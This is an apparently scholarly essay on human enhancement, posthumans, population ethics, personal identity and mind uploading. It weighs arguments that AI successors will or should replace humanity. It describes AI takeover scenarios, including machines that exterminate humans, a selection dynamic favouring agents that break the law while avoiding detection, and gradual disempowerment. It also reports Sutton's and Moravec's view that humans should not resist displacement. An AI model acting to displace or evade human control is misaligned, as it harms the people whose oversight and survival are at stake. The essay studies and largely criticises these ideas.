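# Human enhancement, replacement by superhuman successors, and the weighing of extinction risk

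## The question and six test cases

The human future may include beings far more capable than anyone now alive. They might be people who have altered themselves, the descendants of such people, or machines that people have built. If such beings follow humans, would that fulfil the human future or end it, and does the answer change how much weight to give to the risk of extinction? Someone who thinks a superhuman successor would carry on what matters about humanity can be fairly calm about the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, provided the successor is there to take over, while someone who thinks it would carry on nothing of value has to count the same event among the worst that could happen.

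The word "extinction" obscures this disagreement because it can refer to two different outcomes. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) distinguishes between humanity developing into something so different that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens* and humanity dying out with no meaningful replacement or continuation. *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist in either case, but hardly anyone would feel the same about both, and writers disagree over whether the first should be called extinction at all. Bostrom adds that whatever humanity turns into may itself die out later, so transformation may only postpone annihilation.

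### Transhumanism, enhancement and posthumans

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and feeling. Its premise is that the human species is still at a comparatively early phase of its development. Bostrom defines it as a movement that holds that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially through widely available technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's capacities. His definition also includes the study of these technologies' potential benefits and dangers. Transhumanists do not share a single doctrine. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More, whose own early definition dates from 1990, refers to "philosophies of life" in the plural and admits that writing about a single philosophy is a little daring.

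Most of the practical dispute concerns who gets to choose. According to *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, transhumanists want individuals to have broad discretion over which technologies they use on themselves, and parents normally to have the right to choose enhancements for their children-to-be. Their bioconservative opponents, who include Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, generally oppose using technology to modify human nature because they fear it will undermine human dignity, and they often argue for broad bans.

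Ethicists use "enhancement" for much more modest things than making superhumans. The standard meaning, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), is a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether an intervention is an enhancement depends on its use, so ankle-strengthening surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. By that standard, a healthy student who takes a memory drug has enhanced herself, even if her memory stays well within the range that other people have naturally. Only the most extreme enhancements matter for the question of succession, so from here on "enhancement" means raising the capacities of existing people, or of their offspring, above the present human range.

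According to the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many apparent disagreements about enhancement come from switching between two senses of "human". In the biological sense, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*. In the moral sense, a human is a person, somebody with rights and duties who deserves respect, so a being could stop being human in the biological sense and still be a person.

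Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity far beyond the maximum that any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying fully healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). A woman with an ordinary mind and ordinary feelings who stays fit for five hundred years would qualify. So would a machine with such a capacity that never had a human ancestor, since the definition depends only on what a being can do.

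Bostrom also tells a story of someone gradually becoming posthuman. At first a bad knee heals and the person's mind clears. Difficult books start to make sense, and the person gives up evenings of television for playing in a jazz band and writing a first novel. All of this is within the natural human range. Much later the same person celebrates a 170th birthday, speaks a language that has grown out of English and uses it to share thoughts that no unaugmented human could have. The story supports two easily confused claims, that it could be very good to be posthuman and that it could be very good *for us* to become posthuman. Someone could accept that posthuman lives are very good but deny that existing humans would benefit from becoming posthuman.

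That gap matters for replacement, in which other beings take over the human place in the world while humans die out or dwindle to a token number. A successor is any being, biological or artificial, that takes over that place. Successors may have excellent lives that no human shares.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A conventional world war would be horrible for everybody, but humanity could eventually rebuild. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

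The second half of that definition distinguishes existential risk from extinction risk. A pandemic could kill 95 per cent of the world's population without being an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, if some groups quarantined themselves in time and the species could recover. He would count a collapse that humans survived as existential if nobody could ever again build an advanced civilisation, though he finds it hard to think of a plausible example.

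How the definition applies depends heavily on what "potential" means. Bostrom's 2009 restatement refers to the potential for future *desirable* development, which makes explicit that applying the definition requires some view of which futures are worth having. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine civilisation and still disagree over whether its arrival was a catastrophe.

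### Better for whom?

Much of that disagreement comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The discussion below relies mainly on two positions in this field.

On the total view, as Greaves defines it in *Population axiology*, outcome A is better than outcome B if and only if total well-being is higher in A, and the two are equally good if the totals are equal. The total is the number of individuals multiplied by their average well-being, with zero usually set at the point where a life becomes worth living. Well-being counts towards the total regardless of who has it or what species they are, which is why a case for replacement can start from this view.

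On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the underlying idea: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, ten people live at well-being 5. In the second, ten *different* people live at well-being 9, and the first ten never exist. The totals are 50 and 90, so the second world is better on the total view. On the person-affecting view, the first world is not worse, because it is worse for nobody. The ten who live at 5 have lives worth living and would otherwise never have existed. The ten who would have lived at 9 never exist, so they lose nothing. If the same ten people lived in both worlds, the two views would agree that the first is worse, since each person would be four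 points worse off in it.

Things change again if the ten are already alive. Let the figures stand for well-being over a whole life, and say that the ten are halfway through, with 2.5 points each behind them and 2.5 to come. Someone kills them painlessly and puts the happier ten in their place. The total is now 25 plus 90, or 115, against the 50 that would have resulted from leaving them alone, and the total view ranks the outcome with the killing higher. The person-affecting view ranks it lower, because ten people who existed anyway have each lost half of what their lives would have held, and the newcomers' 90 points do not make up for it. (The total view as stated only ranks outcomes. As Greaves observes, a moral theory can add constraints on what anyone may do to bring the better outcome about, and a ban on killing is the obvious candidate.)

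Given enough time, real choices do replace one population with another, so the example with two entirely different populations is less contrived than it may look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If the parents had waited a few months, or even a fraction of a second, a different child would very probably have been born. Any large policy changes when people conceive, and with whom, and the effects spread until everyone alive is somebody who would not have existed otherwise. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to develop the problem, asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

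Parfit's best-known illustration of the non-identity problem concerns a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. For about two centuries, life is slightly better than it would have been under conservation. After that it is much worse, though still worth living. The people living then cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because under conservation they would never have been born. The choice seems plainly wrong even though it harms nobody in particular. The problem is hardest to solve for anyone who holds that what is bad must be bad for someone.

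A few philosophers respond to the problem by accepting that such choices are not wrong, which is easier to believe of a couple deciding when to have a child than of a community running down its resources. Others argue that a choice can wrong or harm a person without making that person worse off. Many take the problem as a reason to drop the person-affecting idea and judge outcomes impersonally, as in the total view.

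Dropping it causes problems. On the total view, greater numbers can make up for lower well-being, so 200 people at well-being 5 are exactly as good as 100 people at 10 (the figures are from *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey of the field). By the same reasoning, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Person-affecting views have a different problem. If existing can never be better or worse for someone than not existing, then creating a life of unrelenting suffering makes nothing worse, and defenders of these views have to make an exception for such cases. Compromise theories exist, but Greaves reports impossibility theorems that show why none of them pleases everyone. Each theorem proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a set of individually compelling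 principles. On her account, choosing a theory means choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

Decisions about successors are a very clear case of identity-affecting choice. Anyone who builds an artificial mind instead of having a child is deciding who will exist, and so are parents who select among embryos. But the non-identity problem concerns only people whose existence depends on the choice, so it does not excuse harming people who are already alive.

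### The six cases

Arguments about replacement go wrong when one writer is thinking of a benign transformation and another of a massacre. The six cases in the table distinguish such scenarios, and each idea in the later sections will be tested against them.

| Case | Who dies, and how | Who comes after | Can those who come after feel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Nobody dies of the change. Everyone chooses upgrades until, after two centuries, no one alive would count as *Homo sapiens* | The enhanced people and their offspring | Yes |
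| Generational replacement | The last humans die of old age, after people have freely chosen artificial offspring over biological ones | The artificial offspring | The case leaves this open |
| Takeover by flourishing machines | Artificial minds kill all humans | A lasting civilisation of artificial minds | Yes, and they are happy |
| Takeover by unconscious machines | Artificial minds kill all humans | A lasting machine civilisation | No |
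| Permanent standstill | People die as they do now, generation after generation, for a million years | More humans, at today's level, who never become posthuman | Yes |
| Extinction without successors | A pandemic kills every human | No intelligent life on Earth | There is no successor to ask about |

Some of these cases are close to scenarios that researchers take seriously as forecasts. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways intelligent life could end. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He does not say whether the machine would feel anything, whereas one of the two takeover cases specifies that it would and the other that it would not. He also lists an engineered virus, and cites a then-recent accident in which Australian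 researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

The standstill is less plausible. Bostrom argues that to stay near its present level, humanity would have to give up further development everywhere and permanently. For tens of thousands of years or more, no country or underground movement could carry on the research. A very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might conceivably achieve this. Even an improbable case can be useful for finding out what somebody values.

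Several of the cases differ from another in just one important respect, which makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. The killing is identical in the two takeovers, which differ only in whether any feeling exists afterwards. If the artificial offspring in generational replacement are conscious and happy, their world could look just like the one in the takeover by flourishing machines, except that nobody was killed to bring it about. Gradual enhancement also ends without *Homo sapiens*, but if lifespans become long enough, some of the people alive at the end are the same individuals who were there at the start. In the standstill, nobody is replaced, but the future that transhumanists hope for never happens.

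## The claim that humanity is at the end of its evolutionary run

Some writers think a permanent standstill is impossible. They argue that technology has replaced genes as the source of change, that humans cannot keep up with the change they have started, and that enhanced or artificial minds will take over regardless of what anyone wants. The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of this claim in 1863, in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were evolving much as animals had in Darwin's theory, and that people were creating their own successors. His letter called for the destruction of every machine, and the inhabitants of his later novel *Erewhon* destroy most of theirs to preserve their humanity, as the political scientist Charles Rubin recounts in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003).

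In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have usurped it. In an article a year later, he wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final hundred years, and he suggested ways to speed up its departure. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of such views, quotes the line in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

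The science writer Chip Walter offers a gentler, popular version of the claim in *The Human Race Will Come To An End. What's Next?*, an excerpt from his book *Last Ape Standing*. He writes that people have invented a world that does not suit their bodies and drives, and that they will come to an end "rather soon". He expects the change to be something like a caterpillar turning into a butterfly. The new creature, which he calls *Cyber sapiens*, would be part biology and part machine, and it might not notice at first that it had become a new species, any more than the first Neanderthal did. His scenario is close to the gradual enhancement case.

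Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning (training machines by trial, error and reward), has defended the claim repeatedly since 2023. In a talk on AI succession that year, quoted by Torres, he said that machines might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" the succession. At a Toronto event that year, he argued that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In 2025 he urged an Edmonton audience to look at AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*.

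### The argument in four premises

Sutton set out his reasoning most explicitly in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable.

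All four of his steps are predictions, and none of them implies that succession would be good. To get from there to Moravec's cheerfulness, the argument needs a judgement of value as well. Combined with what Walter says about the pace of change, the whole of it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Technology changes much faster than genes.

Premise 2: Engineered or artificial minds will surpass humans in the abilities that decide who controls resources.

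Premise 3: The more competitive displace the less competitive.

Premise 4: This displacement is progress, or at least nobody should resist it.

### Technology and genes

Few people dispute that technology changes faster than genes, but estimates of how much faster can be exaggerated. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. A million generations in eighty years would mean a new one about every 42 minutes, whereas a large model now takes weeks or months to train. But the premise that technology changes faster holds without his figure, since even one new AI generation every six months would come to 160 in eighty years, compared with about three human generations.

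Walter's evidence that humans are already failing to keep up is much weaker. He cites American figures (68 per cent overweight, three in ten depressed, 42 per cent irritable or angry) and treats stress as a sign that an organism no longer fits its environment. But in evolutionary terms, an organism is unfit if it leaves few descendants, and anxious, overweight people can have as many children as anyone else. Bostrom describes a similar mismatch in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and sees a benefit in it. People's inherited dispositions no longer maximise their number of offspring, so couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. This is partly why incomes have been able to grow faster than population.

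People could also use technology to enhance themselves, and Sutton's conclusion explicitly allows for augmented humans. The first premise, about the speed of technology, therefore supports gradual enhancement as much as replacement by machines.

### Intelligence and resources

Premise 2 claims that machines will become more intelligent than people and that intelligence brings control of resources. For the first claim, Patel cites the Go program AlphaGo, which could beat any human player, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton adds that AlphaZero improved by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience.

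General intelligence is a much bigger problem than Go, and in 2026 informed people still disagreed about how near it was. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience. One of the main obstacles is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but he considers this "totally curable". A keynote at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defended treating AI as a normal technology unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco think this discontinuity may be only months away. These disagreements concern timing and method,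 and none gives a reason to think that machines could never surpass humans.

Intelligence leads to power less reliably than Sutton suggests. The most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. Control of resources also depends on law, force, alliances and who already owns what. Sutton remarks in the same interview that most of humanity has no influence over nation states or atomic bombs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a better mechanism, in which machines can replace people without outwitting them, simply by being more attractive to employ. An AI system can work without fatigue, and copying it takes only computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for machines. A company that insists on strict human oversight may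 then lose business to one that lets machines make the decisions. Machines could therefore take over much of the economy while their intelligence remained uneven.

### Displacement without a takeover

Hendrycks gives a general reason to expect displacement. Natural selection, he argues, does not require genes. It requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions, and AI systems can easily meet them. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whichever succeed. Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, the central equation for how traits evolve, which makes no reference to biology. In its standard form it is

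Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of a trait each individual has, w is how many copies that individual leaves, a bar marks an average, and the last term covers changes that occur during copying.

Suppose half of all AI agents follow the rule "never break the law" and the other half follow "don't get caught breaking the law". (The rules are from Hendrycks, but the numbers here are invented.) The second group gets slightly more done, so people copy its agents 10 per cent more often in each round. If the copies are exact, the last term is zero, and the law-abiding share falls from 50 to 47.6 per cent after one round and to below 1 per cent after fifty. Buyers' slight preference for results is enough to cause this decline, even if no machine plots anything.

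Hendrycks calls such winning traits selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. A lion is selfish in this sense when it kills cubs fathered by a rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, concludes that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states now serve people tolerably well largely because they need them. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up around 70 per cent. Governments need citizens who work and pay taxes. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income and much of their leverage over the state. Redistribution would help with income but could reduce their leverage further, because they would rely on the government for money when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

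The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans stay prosperous through investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. In 2004, Bostrom similarly distinguished a species that loses its resources and dies out from one that survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Only dying out or dwindling to a token number counts as replacement here, so someone could accept premise 3 and still expect humans to survive indefinitely.

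There are also reasons to doubt that the process would run its course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This is a fair worry about any scenario in which institutions decay while the industry that relies on them keeps advancing. Selection also needs competition, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. Premise 3 therefore describes what happens if people fail to coordinate in this way.

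Still, Hendrycks and Kulveit's group accept something close to Sutton's predictions but reach the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks wants both constraints on AI systems and institutions that encourage cooperation, so that selfish designs do not win. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, and even the prosperous version as an enormous loss of human potential. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Both therefore disagree with Sutton mostly about premise 4.

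### Why the winners may not be worth having

*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) cites a definition from the news site Vox, which says successionists believe that AI is "our rightful heir", the next step in cosmic evolution. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step". The claim that this step is natural and the claim that it is desirable need separate arguments. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he could see no option other than permanent human disempowerment once superintelligence arrived, though it was not the outcome he preferred.

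Sutton often moves from the claim that AI will succeed humanity to the claim that people should welcome it. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he argues that if AI is the next stage of cosmic development and nothing can prevent it, people should embrace it. But people do not embrace everything inevitable, and the eventual death of the sun, for example, is no cause for pride. Sutton makes a better argument in his interview with Patel. Humans make children without understanding how the children's minds work, whereas designed minds can understand and deliberately alter their own kind. He sees this transition from replication to design as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. Even so, a new stage could be worse than the last one. Design would not end selection either, because on Hendrycks's account selection occurs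 whether successful traits spread by reproduction or by imitation.

Bostrom's 2004 paper is the most detailed case against trusting that process. He disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past success gives good grounds for expecting it to continue in desirable directions. If life died out before intelligence evolved on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it emerged, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken rise from simple cells to intelligence. Seeing such a record is therefore no evidence that progress was likely. Even if progress was likely, the trend could change, and Bostrom offers two scenarios in which complexity keeps increasing while everything valuable disappears.

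The first involves uploads, which are human minds copied from scanned brains onto computers. Uploads that compete for work start paying specialists to do parts of their thinking, beginning with arithmetic, then language, and eventually the management of their own lives. Those who prefer to keep their whole minds lose out to more efficient rivals. If the most efficient arrangement of modules is not conscious, the result could be a brilliant, wealthy society in which no one is conscious. Bostrom does not object to replacing neurons with silicon, since he thinks a conscious machine could matter as much as a person. He also accepts that this outcome might not occur, because modules might work well only in roughly human combinations. But if it did, a process that started like gradual enhancement would end in the same kind of world as the takeover by unconscious machines, even if there were no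 massacre and nobody ever chose that outcome.

In the second scenario, the survivors are conscious but have few experiences worth having. People enjoy humour, love, games and friendship because the underlying dispositions were once adaptive, and competition might come to favour only drudgery. This is more likely if minds are easy to copy. If an upload could double its numbers every day, after 33 days there would be more copies of one individual than there are living humans. No economy could grow that fast. Even expansion through space at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential. Average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving no room for activities that did not pay.

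One hopeful reply is that behaviour that looks useless has always had a function. Peacocks grow extravagant tails, and people dance and write poetry, partly to advertise qualities that others cannot observe directly. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve what people care about. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads could reproduce without sex. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly might take fewer resources than a display. Some displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, also have no intrinsic value.

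Moravec makes a similar concession. In a passage that Rubin quotes, he writes that even immortal uploads would have to "die bit by bit", giving up parts of themselves to keep pace with "evolving competitors". The beings who displace humans would face the same pressure that allowed them to displace us, so a successor worth having today might not remain worth having.

All of this depends on separating fitness from value. Bostrom's example is a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good. His remedy relies on the fact that fitness also depends on the surroundings, including laws and taxes, which people can change.

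He considers two ways to preserve "eudaemonic" agents, which retain consciousness and an interest in enjoyable activities. One is to prevent more ruthless competitors from arising. Careful copying could eliminate random mutations, but new kinds of agent would still emerge through learning, enhancement and combinations of modules, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to get ahead. The other is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Markets would not do this by themselves, because ruthless agents might steal, values might drift over generations, and a million people who all wanted eudaemonic minds to survive might each leave the expense to the others.

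A single country could not control evolution either, since every subsidy would put it at a disadvantage against countries that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that control would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a benevolent superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code able to enforce itself. His two large caveats are that nobody knows whether the dystopian course is the default and that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

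### Necessary and desirable

Rubin argues against people who present replacement as both necessary and desirable. Something can be both, as most people would say of growing up, but each claim needs its own support. He finds the case for necessity weak. It rests either on an evolutionary imperative or on the thought that if "we" do not build the machines, "they" will, and neither shows that refusing or setting limits is impossible. If people can refuse, the promised benefits have to justify the change.

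Rubin does not think that they can. Advocates have to describe the machine future in terms that appeal to humans, such as immortality and freedom from bodily limits. Yet they also say that the new beings will be radically unlike humans, so humans would have little idea what those beings regard as good. Rubin compares this to asking a lemur-like ancestor to imagine a good human life. The ancestor's bafflement would not show that human lives are no better than a lemur's. Similar ignorance about the successors is still a reason against confidence, and someone with no idea what they will value has little reason to let them replace humanity. Rubin adds that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide, and that if humans can now guide evolution, they may as well do so for their own benefit.

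Sutton's strongest reply is to give up the idea that whatever wins is good. He has partly done so already, telling Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes and that people should try to make the future good. He could then argue that, if the first three premises are right, stopping succession would take an authority powerful enough to restrain every laboratory and state on Earth, and that such an authority could be more dangerous than the machines. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his warning that centralised authorities will take too much power and abuse it. He prefers decentralised cooperation. Bostrom concedes the risk of permanent oppression, so this is a serious reply to him as well as to Rubin. Sutton could add that most people have never controlled the future, and that having got here first does not entitle humans to keep control of it.

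This reply does not appeal to cosmic destiny, but it also does not establish that people should be content with whatever successors they get. Sutton says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring. Patel answers that kinship would not settle much, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them. Patel suggests giving AIs robust values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubts that there are universal values everyone could agree on, but he proposes one condition, that change should be voluntary.

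That condition rules out both takeovers and permits generational replacement, so Sutton, too, judges successions by something other than who wins. The condition is also hard to reconcile with premise 3. If people who decline to upgrade or to hand over decisions lose their livelihoods to those who accept, as weavers did to the power loom, they may have little real freedom to refuse.

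## Where enhancement ends and replacement begins

Even when a change is wholly voluntary, it can be unclear who benefits. People might freely choose every upgrade in a long series until nobody alive resembles them. Whether they have improved or replaced themselves depends on what has to continue for the result to count as theirs.

According to Parfit (1982), philosophers who disagree about persons can agree that a nation's survival just consists in several continuities (demographic, territorial, cultural and political), which are partly matters of degree. Poland had no state of its own for most of the nineteenth century, but its people and their language carried on. Anyone who knows this knows what happened to Poland, whether or not they would say it "survived". When humans give way to other beings, the person, the line of descent, the species and the values can likewise each continue or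 end.

### Four kinds of continuity

A person continues if somebody in the future has the right links of memory, character and consciousness to them. A species continues as long as it has living members. Values continue if future beings still care about much the same things as people do today, such as friendship and fairness, and act accordingly.

A line of descent continues if each generation comes from the one before. The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, argues for a "wide" notion of descent that covers artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds as well as biological offspring. Technology may intervene in reproduction to any degree, and a purely biological notion would leave out many of the beings that people have reason to worry about.

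Families show that one of these continuities can exist without another. An adopted daughter may carry on her parents' values but not their biological line, while a biological son who rejects everything they stand for continues only the line. The results for the six test cases are below.

| Case | Person | Line of descent | *Homo sapiens* | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Partly, for anyone who lives through the change | Yes | No | Depends on which upgrades people choose |
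| Generational replacement | No | Only in the wide sense | No | Depends on what people pass on to their artificial offspring |
| Takeover by flourishing machines | No | Only in the wide sense | No | Unknown: the machines are happy, but they may care about quite different things |
| Takeover by unconscious machines | No | Only in the wide sense | No | At most as goals that nobody feels anything about |
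| Permanent standstill | Only within each lifetime | Yes | Yes | Probably in part, though a million years is a long time |
| Extinction without successors | No | No | No | No |

The standstill row shows that, even in the ordinary course of history, new people replace nearly everyone within about a century. Hardly anyone calls this the replacement of humanity, because descent, the species and many of the values continue. People who fear replacement by machines must therefore fear something other than different individuals being alive.

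Generational replacement and the takeover by flourishing machines have much the same entries because the four continuities describe only what remains after a change. They leave out how the change came about, which matters a great deal in judging it. Wide descent is also a weak form of continuity, since machines that exterminated their makers would still be their descendants.

Technology has been altering the human species for a long time, sometimes unintentionally, so the species is less fixed than it may seem. Roden cites the claim that dairy farming, which he dates to around 10,000 BC, created conditions that favoured adults able to digest milk.

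### Parfit on survival

Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, argued that the question "would it still be me?" need not have a definite answer or great importance, though most people assume it has both. He argued that although the logic of personal identity is all-or-nothing, its nature is a matter of degree.

The degrees come from psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links between stages of a person's life. For example, a man may remember his wedding, still mean to finish the book he began last year, and have the same quick temper he had at twenty. There can be many or few such links. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping links, and it can join two stages that share no direct links.

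Thomas Reid showed in 1785 why memory and continuity must be kept apart, with an example that the philosopher Susan Schneider retells in *Future Minds* (2008). A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory alone made somebody the same person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is a contradiction. Continuity avoids this contradiction because a chain of memories connects the general to the boy through the officer.

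Parfit argues against the importance of identity with a case of division. Suppose surgeons move the two halves of a woman's brain into separate bodies, and each half keeps working with many of her memories and traits. There are now two people, so she cannot be identical to both, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet if only one transplant had worked, most people who accept a psychological view of identity would say that she had survived. It would be strange if she died because the other transplant worked too. Parfit concludes that what matters is a relation she has to both people, even though she is identical to neither.

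*Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) describes Parfit's Relation R as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause. Because any cause counts, the links can run through a machine instead of a living brain, and Parfit could hold that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival".

### One per cent a year

Suppose that a woman replaces 1 per cent of her mental makeup every year: some memories, skills, tastes, beliefs and traits of character, always for something she considers better. To do any sums, one has to assume that a mind divides into parts of equal importance. Assume also that each year's 1 per cent falls at random on whatever is in her mind at the time, including earlier replacements. The share of the original left after *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which gives

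- 60.5 per cent after 50 years,
- 36.6 per cent after 100 years,
- 4.9 per cent after 300 years.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If she always replaced a part of her original makeup, half of it would be left after 50 years and none after 100. The assumption of equal importance is even more doubtful. A taste for coffee and all memory of one's children might take up similar amounts of mental space, but nobody would think losing them equally serious.

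Under either pattern of replacement, she always keeps 99 per cent of what she had the year before, so by the measure of continuity she survives all 300 years. Her connectedness to her original self, however, has almost disappeared by then under the random pattern and has disappeared entirely under the other. Parfit's Relation R includes both continuity and connectedness, so the sensible description is that she survives to a degree that falls with time.

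Every step can count as an enhancement because she compares each change only with the year before. If her memory improves or her temper softens, she is better off by her own standards, but those standards are also changing. On the random pattern, the woman who approves the change in year 200 has only 13 per cent of her original makeup. The woman of year 0 never gets to judge the change as a whole, and she might have been appalled by it. If all 300 years of change happened overnight, her friends would probably say that a stranger had taken her place.

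Schneider describes a similar path for an imaginary technophile, who starts with an internet connection in the retina and some extra circuitry for working memory. By 2060, after many small alterations, this person is posthuman. By 2600, there is no real intellectual difference between the technophile and a superintelligent machine. Schneider suspects that the series of alterations as a whole might be suicide, even though no single one looks like it.

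If the woman added to her mind instead of replacing parts of it, and it grew by 1 per cent a year, it would be about twenty times its original size after 300 years. The original would then make up 5.1 per cent of the whole, almost the same share as when parts were replaced, but every memory and trait would still be there. A small remaining share therefore does not by itself show that someone has been replaced. It also matters whether the rest of the original has been lost or only added to.

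### Moving a mind to a computer

Uploading would keep a person's mind but change what it runs on. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes three main forms. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and then simulate the whole brain. In gradual uploading, tiny devices might each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no original neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact, but Chalmers saw no scanning technology on the horizon that was precise enough.

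Chalmers asks whether the upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person. To answer the first question, he imagines the gradual method working perfectly, with each replacement doing exactly what the old neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, people would go about with half their experience missing while sincerely insisting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both so implausible that he expects consciousness to remain throughout. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

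An upload could be conscious and still not be the person who was uploaded. Suppose a computer receives a copy of Dave's mind while Dave walks away unharmed. Chalmers calls the two resulting beings BioDave and DigiDave. The natural view is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. On this reasoning, destructive uploading kills the original person and leaves a digital copy.

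Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. In his example, silicon circuits replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Only the material changes, whereas the woman above was changing what she remembered and cared about. If Dave survives each month's operation, he survives all hundred. Anyone who denies this has to say that one small replacement killed him, even if each operation replaced only a single neuron. If replacement over a hundred months seems safe, it is hard to see why it would not be safe over hours or minutes, and the limiting case is replacing the whole brain at once.

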